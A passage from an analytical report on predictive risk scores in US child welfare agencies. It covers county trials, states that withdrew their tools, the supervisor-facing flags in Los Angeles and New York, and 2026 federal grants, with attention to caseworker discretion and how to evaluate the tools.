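The reasoning also has a gap. To explain why teams did not investigate more high-scoring children, the researchers point out that a child at high risk may gain little from another visit. This distinction between risk and benefit also applies to the mandate. The average harm among screened-out children limits how many hospital visits an investigation could prevent, but it doesn't show how many it would prevent. It also leaves out neglected children who never reach a hospital.

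Staff might also behave differently under a mandate. A team that must investigate every case scored 20 may stop looking closely at the allegation, or it may spend the time saved on harder cases. If the number of investigators stayed the same, some lower-scoring families would no longer get a visit. The estimate assumes that none of this changes. It gives Larimer no good reason to adopt a mandate, but it does not show that a mandate would do worse, and it is even weaker evidence about a default that supervisors can override.

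The results on fairness need fewer assumptions, because they depend only on which children the algorithm would have selected. The algorithm alone would have selected more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation than the teams did. The finding that the score helped teams treat low-scoring Black children more like other low-scoring children is much less certain. Only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, and the effect is not distinguishable from zero in the preregistered version of the test. It is also unclear whether the score narrowed gaps in children's health. Earlier drafts reported strong evidence that it did, but this came from an error in a statistical test, and the corrected estimates could be due to chance.

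### More placements in Northampton County

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial of a score given to supervisors in Northampton County, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny. The trial covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors with the score also had the usual case records.

Here staff decisions did follow the score. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. It also reduced later referrals for maltreatment. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities, and conclude that a score can improve targeting while staff keep their discretion.

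The extra placements could reduce later referrals automatically, so the fall in referrals does not necessarily mean less maltreatment. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a teacher or neighbour might report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 percent of high-risk children at home are referred again, compared with 5 percent of those in care. Raising placements from 10 to 15 in every 100 children would cut the expected number of children referred again from 36.5 to 34.75, or by about 5 percent, even if those who stayed at home were no safer.

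Placement is also a poor measure of success because removal can save a child's life but can also harm a child who would have been safe at home with some help. More removals among high-scoring children show that the score influenced decisions. Judging whether those decisions were right would require comparing how the additional children fared in care with how similar children fared with their parents.

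### Why staff followed high scores in one county and not another

| | Douglas | Larimer | Northampton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who saw the score | Screening teams, after a first decision | Screening teams, before deliberating | Supervisors, with the case records |
| Response to high scores | Slightly more investigations | No increase in investigations | More placements and services |
| Main evidence of benefit | Slightly shorter discussions | Less harm in hospital records | Fewer later referrals |
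| Main weakness | Too few cases to judge children's outcomes | Results may depend on a few dozen children | Placements may themselves reduce referrals |

The difference probably arises partly because staff were making different decisions. A screening team needs a new allegation that meets the legal standard, and many high-scoring families in Larimer already had an open case or a recent investigation. A supervisor choosing which existing cases to examine more closely does not need a new allegation, and so has more reason to act on history alone.

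The effect of a score also depends on who has the authority to act on it. Larimer teams had to agree unanimously, so a high score could change a decision only if all of the roughly five members accepted it, and any of them might know why it did not apply. A supervisor can act without persuading colleagues, which makes it easier to respond to a good warning but also to overreact to a bad one. Grimon and Mills found hints that the score reduced harm more in larger teams, but the differences could be due to chance, and the county did not assign team sizes at random.

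The trials also look more contradictory than they are because they measured different things. Removals in Larimer hardly changed, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a half, so the trial could easily have missed an increase in placements like Northampton's. Repeat referrals in Larimer fell by 5 percent, which could also be due to chance.

Repeat referrals are a noisy measure because they depend on who sees the child. In Larimer, repeat referrals from the police fell by 12.5 percent and those from education professionals rose by 7.6 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. Grimon and Mills consider police reports more reliable than those from education professionals, and hospital records a better test than either. If they are right, the Northampton result would be more convincing if hospital records supported it.

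The benefits reported in Larimer and Northampton therefore don't confirm each other. There is evidence that serious injuries fell in Larimer without a clear fall in referrals, while in Northampton referrals fell after more children went into care. Both results are compatible with a useful score, but they would support different decisions about how closely staff should follow it.

### What a trial of discretion would need

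Each of the three trials compared decisions made with a score to decisions made without one, under the county's existing rules. None randomly varied how much discretion staff had. The rules differed between counties. In Douglas, managers planned to review high-scoring referrals that teams screened out, which may be why high scores had slightly more influence on investigations there. But the counties also differed in their families, their models and when teams saw the score, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of discretion.

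A direct test would show the score to all staff. Half of the households would come under the current rules. For the other half, staff would investigate by default above a certain score, unless a supervisor overrode the default. The researchers would compare children's health, unnecessary investigations and removals between the two halves. They would also need to record the overrides, because a default that supervisors usually overrode would barely differ from an optional score.

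Such a trial would have to be large. If the choice of rule changed the harm index by 0.025, half the effect that access to the score had in Larimer, the standard error would also have to be half as large. That would take four times as many children, or about 18,700, and recruiting them at Larimer's pace would take 68 months. Several counties would therefore have to run the trial together, with the same default and the same rules for overriding it.

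## Agencies that withdrew a tool or kept scores from caseworkers

Illinois stopped using a risk score in 2017 because its director thought the score did not work, and Oregon stopped in 2022 to reduce racial disparities in who gets investigated. Neither state's officials cited a loss of caseworker discretion. New York City and Los Angeles County still use scores but give them to reviewers or supervisors, not to the caseworker investigating the family. The caseworker does not see the score, but other people's decisions about her case may still depend on it.

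### Illinois and the 90 percent scores

The non-profit Eckerd Connects developed the Illinois tool while leading child welfare services in Hillsborough County, Florida, according to The Chronicle of Social Change's *Illinois Drops Rapid Safety Feedback Predictive Analytics Tool*. George Sheldon, who became director of the Illinois department in 2015 after a series of child deaths, made the tool central to his reforms. Eckerd and a partner company searched the department's files and gave children named in abuse allegations a score from 1 to 100, according to the Chicago Tribune's *Data mining program designed to predict child abuse proves unreliable, DCFS says*.

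The program scored far too many children near the top of its scale. Gizmodo's *Illinois Scraps Child Abuse Prediction Software* repeats the Tribune's finding that it gave 4,100 children a 90 percent probability of death or serious injury, and 369 children a 100 percent probability. If the percentages had been accurate, about 3,700 of the 4,100 would have died or been seriously injured.

A caseworker who believed a score of 90 could hardly justify leaving the child at home, but one who had seen several children with that score come to no harm would have good reason to ignore the next one, even if it was right. The scores were also little help in deciding whom to visit first, because thousands of children had nearly the same score. If a supervisor needed three hours (an invented figure) to review each of the 4,100 files, reviewing them all would take about six people a year.

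Eckerd later said that the scores were never probabilities. WCBU's *DCFS Ends Predictive Program* (2017) reports that it regretted having used language that suggested otherwise. The score was meant to show how closely a child's case matched those of children who had died or suffered severe maltreatment. A close match can still mean a low risk, because severe harm is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one child in 1,000 suffers severe harm, and that 80 percent of those children match the pattern closely, as do 5 percent of the rest. For a child who matches, the chance of severe harm is

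(0.8 × 0.001) / (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 1.6%

At that rate, about 65 of the 4,100 children would suffer severe harm. A supervisor might reasonably want a second look at all 4,100 cases, but not the emergency response that "90 percent" seems to warrant.

The tool also failed to flag two children under the age of two who died after repeated allegations. Beverly Walker, Sheldon's successor, told the Tribune that the program "didn't seem to be predicting much". The Illinois tool missed these children even though its list was very long. With a shorter list, two missed deaths would not be enough to condemn a model, since any list short enough to be useful will miss some children.

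Eckerd Connects stood by the model and blamed errors in the department's data, which it said the department had acknowledged. The department's plans suggest that it also saw a problem with its records. It wanted to change how it linked investigations and was considering a change in the law so that it could keep records of unproven allegations (Associated Press, 2017). More complete records might improve a forecast, but they would also include more of the malicious calls that caseworkers try to discount.

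### Oregon's return to a structured assessment

Oregon modelled its Safety at Screening Tool on Allegheny County's tool. Hotline workers saw a numerical risk score when they decided whether to send a social worker to a family. On May 19, 2022, the agency's deputy director emailed staff that they would stop using the tool at the end of June, according to Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services Ends Its Use of Child Abuse Risk* (2022). New Hampshire Public Radio (2022) reports that the decision followed "extensive analysis" and was meant to reduce disparities in which families the state investigates.

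A few weeks earlier, the Associated Press had reported that Allegheny's tool flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for "mandatory" investigation when first in use. According to PBS News' *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (2022), that review covered Pennsylvania's tool, so it was not direct evidence about Oregon's. Oregon's concern was reasonable, but withdrawing a score does not necessarily reduce disparities. Allegheny's racial gap in screening was, if anything, wider before the county adopted its score.

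The state also had an administrative reason. According to Tech Newsday's *Oregon Scraps AI Tool Used In Child Welfare System* (2022), a spokesman said the algorithm would no longer be necessary because it did not fit the new screening process, which uses Structured Decision Making. The Oregon Department of Human Services' hotline manual, *SDM® Screening and Response Time Assessment* (2024), shows that the structured assessment was still in place two years later.

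The change probably gave hotline workers more influence over the tool's result, but it may not have given them more discretion, which depends on how closely the agency ties decisions to that result.

California also gave up a statewide project. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025), drawing on reporting by The Imprint, describes a pilot that began in 2016 and was meant to prioritise the highest-risk hotline calls. The state moved away from it after three years, and a state report concluded that the tool would not make children safer and could increase racial bias.

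### Los Angeles County's flag for supervisors

Caseworker discretion influenced the design in Los Angeles. Los Angeles County DCFS's *The Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Pilot* (2022) lists the county's lessons from a state model that it says was built only for evaluation. Workers had said that a model should add to their observations, insights and discretion without replacing them. The state had advised against using a model at any specific decision point, but thought it might help agencies offer services or manage staff. The county therefore runs its model between decisions, after the hotline has opened an investigation, and nobody is supposed to use the result to decide whether to remove a child or open a case.

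The model flags an investigation if it falls in the top 10 percent for risk and involves at least one child aged 10 or younger. One flagged investigation concerned the alleged neglect and emotional abuse of an infant and a one-year-old. One of the adults had lost parental rights to other children. The flag appears on a report that supervisors already used to track open investigations.

A flag calls for closer supervision but not for any particular finding. The supervisor might consult a manager early, assign a second investigator, hold a meeting with other specialists or arrange services to keep the family together. Caseworkers have no access to the tool, but they learn about the extra supervision because they have to take part in it.

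The county held its design sessions with supervisors and managers in late 2020, and its first listed meeting with union members was in February 2021. This order made sense for a tool that supervisors would use, but it meant that the people whose work would be supervised more closely joined the discussion after much of the design work was done.

Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues report that 57 percent of children in the model's top tenth entered foster care within two years, compared with 8 percent of other investigated children. The top tenth included 41 percent of all the children who entered care, so a supervisor who treated every unflagged family as low risk would overlook most of those children. The report also wrongly states that the model's AUC of 0.83 means it classified 83 percent of cases correctly.

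The county's main evidence of benefit is a comparison between offices. In the months after an investigation, deaths and near-deaths were 23 percent less common for flagged investigations in the three pilot offices than for equally high-risk investigations elsewhere. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues describe the difference as statistically significant. Flagged families in the pilot offices also received more staff contacts and other services on average, and those whose children stayed at home had fewer later referrals.

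Comparing high-risk families with each other is sensible, but the county did not choose the pilot offices at random. Those offices may have had better managers, or a rate of serious harm that was already falling. They also received a new summary of the family's history for every open investigation, and their managers met regularly with the research team. The 23 percent is therefore an estimate for the flag, the summaries and the meetings together, and the flag alone may have contributed much less.

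A rough calculation shows how many incidents the result would need. If the pilot offices would otherwise have had *E* deaths and near-deaths, chance alone would typically change the number by about √*E*. For a 23 percent fall to be significant at the usual 5 percent level,

0.23 × *E* / √*E* ≥ 1.96, so *E* ≥ 73

That means about 73 expected incidents and 56 actual ones, even with no uncertainty about the rate in other offices. Los Angeles County DCFS's *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety* gives the period as August 2021 to December 2023. At the early pace of about 50 flagged investigations a month, the pilot offices would have had about 1,460 over that period, so 56 incidents would be one for every 26 investigations. This is possible if the researchers defined near-deaths broadly or if many investigations involved several children. Still, anyone relying on the percentage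 should first check how many incidents it represents.

The Children's Data Network helped build the model and also worked on the analysis, which found no increase in racial disparities in the pilot offices. The county then adopted the tool permanently. Three more offices began using it in June 2025, seven in February 2026 and five in April, and the last was due to start in late summer. Once every office uses the tool, none will be left for a simple comparison, although researchers could use the different start dates to test the result again. FREOPP, a think tank that favours these tools, has credited Allegheny County with the same 23 percent fall, apparently by mistake.

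### Closing investigations in Los Angeles

The county's newer flag, for low-risk investigations, prompts staff to consider reversing a decision the hotline has just made. Regional managers could already close such investigations, for example when a phone call showed that a visit was unnecessary. The people at the review meeting decide by consensus, and a manager must approve any closure. In the Torrance office, the family's assigned caseworker gathers the information and takes part. In the other two pilot offices, a rotating group does this, so the assigned caseworker may learn of the review only if the investigation continues.

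Workload can influence these reviews. A caseworker who prepared one normally got no credit if the team closed the investigation, and went straight back into the rotation for new families. Torrance now gives credit, but supervisors there first check which families qualify, to keep caseworkers from proposing closures just to earn it.

An earlier review gives a reason for caution about low scores. Agency staff examined 40 low-scoring referrals involving Black children to find investigations the hotline need not have opened. None involved an allegation of physical or sexual abuse, and none had led to a substantiated allegation or an open case. Yet the reviewers considered the investigations appropriate because many of the families, often reported for domestic violence, needed follow-up and services. The reviewers may have been reluctant to fault their colleagues at the hotline, but they had also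 read accounts of the families that the model could not use.

Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues conclude that front-line staff are willing to use the algorithm to revisit screening decisions. They report how many investigations were flagged but not how many of those staff closed, so it is unclear how often revisiting a decision changed the outcome. The county planned to start recording closures and later referrals of the same children in May 2026.

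### New York City's unseen flag

New York City's Administration for Children's Services has used a score since 2018 to choose investigations for extra review. The Markup obtained the agency's internal audit, which describes a model with 279 variables, including the family's neighbourhood and the mother's age. The model's developers used cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child. Just Tech's *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* describes two models trained on cases from 2009 to 2017. The city may have retrained the model, or the two accounts may partly concern different models. The agency briefly disclosed the tool and a related one in the city's yearly reports on automated systems, but several child welfare lawyers and advocates first heard of it from The Markup.

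The agency can review only 200 or 300 cases a month. When the algorithm flags a case, a senior specialist may hold an "action meeting" with the investigators and direct them to take steps they might otherwise have skipped, such as interviewing relatives or consulting a clinical expert. The agency does not tell the caseworker, the family or the family's lawyer about the flag.

According to the audit, the model's predictions of severe harm are "more likely to be incorrect than correct". Such harm is rare, and the rarity of the predicted event also made the Illinois percentages misleading. New York handles this problem better by limiting reviews to the number its specialists can manage, so the score has to rank cases usefully but does not have to be right about each family. The audit found that the model predicted past harm more accurately than the agency's earlier criteria, such as whether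 a child was under one or a caretaker had abused drugs or alcohol.

It is unknown whether the reviews help children. A spokeswoman told The Markup that the agency had not studied their effect on outcomes, including removals, and that designing an experiment to do so was not feasible. But an agency with many more investigations than reviews is well placed to run one. Each month it could take the 200 cases closest to the cut-off, review 100 of them at random, and compare the two groups' outcomes. Severe harm is too rare for a quick answer, but removals and repeat referrals would be easier to study. About half of these children already go without a review, so random selection would not withhold more help than the agency does now.

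### Can the caseworker answer?

Hiding a score from a caseworker can protect her judgment, but whether it does depends on what the people who act on the score can tell her to do.

| Tool | Who acts on the score | What they can do | What the investigating caseworker can challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny screening | Call screener and supervisor | Open an investigation | The score does not affect her instructions after that |
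| Los Angeles, high risk | Supervisor and managers | Supervise more closely and arrange services | The supervisor's reasons, in discussion |
| Los Angeles, low risk | Review team and manager | Close the investigation | The proposed closure, if her office includes her |
| New York City | Senior specialists | Direct further steps | The instruction, but not the flag behind it |

Allegheny County Department of Human Services keeps the score from investigators, but they can still reach their own conclusions once they visit the family.

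In New York, the caseworker also forms her impression of the family without the score, but a specialist can change what she does next. Suppose the model flags a family partly because of an old injury report, and the caseworker knows that a doctor later explained the injury. She could tell the specialist this if she knew about the flag, but she may hear only that she should interview the child's teacher. The specialist may also assume the flag reflects something serious and read an ambiguous file that way. Hiding the score from the caseworker would then have moved the risk of automation bias to someone who has never met the family.

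The arrangement has a reasonable defence. The agency has to choose cases for review somehow, senior staff could direct investigators before the model existed, and an instruction to interview a teacher can be good or bad whatever prompted it. But the earlier criteria were facts the caseworker could see and discuss, such as a child's age. A score built from 279 variables is much harder to challenge, even for a caseworker who knows it exists. Parents' lawyers are even less able to challenge it, since the case files they receive do not mention the tool.

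New York could keep most of the benefit of secrecy by having the caseworker record her own assessment first. The specialist would then tell her that the model had flagged the case, list the main factors and ask whether any were out of date. Knowing about the flag might influence the rest of her investigation, but it would let her correct the specialist before the family faced unnecessary interviews. The Los Angeles arrangement for high-risk families is closer to this, because the caseworker and supervisor discuss the family. It still depends on whether the supervisor is willing to hear that the flag is wrong.

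### The federal position in 2026

The federal government is now encouraging states to move in the opposite direction from Oregon. *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*, an issue brief published by the Administration for Children and Families in March 2026, describes the assessments that workers fill in by hand as slow, prone to human error and poor at predicting harm. It recommends predictive risk models for screening hotline reports, supervising investigations, staffing and matching children with foster homes. The summary cites randomised trials and other studies as showing the "potential" to improve safety and reduce disparities. "Potential" fairly describes the trial evidence, but the summary is more definite when it describes the models as more accurate and consistent than the older tools.

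The summary's key points do not mention overrides. According to FREOPP, the full brief repeatedly tells agencies to support professional judgment, not replace it. Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) reports that an internal Administration for Children and Families report cautions that the tools are no substitute for a strong workforce and that agencies need feedback on whether the tools work.

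In May the Administration for Children and Families offered $6 million for state, territorial and tribal child welfare agencies to test predictive models over three years. Its *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) lists the conditions.

| Subject | What the grant notice requires | What it leaves to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Professional judgment | Applicants must explain how they will combine the model with judgment and oversight | Whose judgment prevails in a disagreement |
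| Override | The monitoring plan should cover risk thresholds, including "opportunities for clinical overrides" | Who may override, and whether anyone records the reasons |
| Consultation | Families and community stakeholders take part in design and oversight | Whether they, or caseworkers, can reject the tool |
| Evaluation | Applicants must measure activities and outcomes | Whether to include a comparison group |

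The competition's scoring criteria cover professional judgment and risk thresholds but do not mention overrides, so an applicant could score well without a detailed plan for them. Caseworkers appear mainly as people who should adopt the model. Applicants must explain how they will "support workforce adoption and utilization", and they earn credit for having worked with practitioners to make tools usable and ethical. An agency could do all of this without asking caseworkers whether they want a score.

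The notice gives applicants credit for experience with "ethical and equity considerations", but it also bars them, to the extent the law permits, from spending the money on diversity, equity and inclusion activities, including related research. An agency may be unsure whether it could use the grant to study racial gaps in its own screening, the problem that led Oregon to withdraw its tool.

The agency announced the awards in August. According to OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026), the recipients are Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Each gets roughly $600,000. StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* reports 21 applications and projects ranging from sorting hotline calls to reducing paperwork. Alex Adams,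 the assistant secretary in charge, said they all focus on "decision support, not decision making". Staff make every decision in New York's system too, so a tool can fit that description and still leave a caseworker unable to find out why a specialist has stepped in.

The first plans are still general. Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (2026) describes a statewide system that the department will build itself, partly to identify at-risk families before a crisis. The department also promises staff training, rules for ethical use and an evaluation. Indiana Department of Child Services' *DCS to receive grant from ACF* (2026) lists similar commitments, in nearly the same words as the federal announcement. Neither state's announcement specifies who will see a score or who can override it. The pilots were due to begin on September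 30, 2026. States without a grant can already claim federal money for half of certain costs of building their own model.
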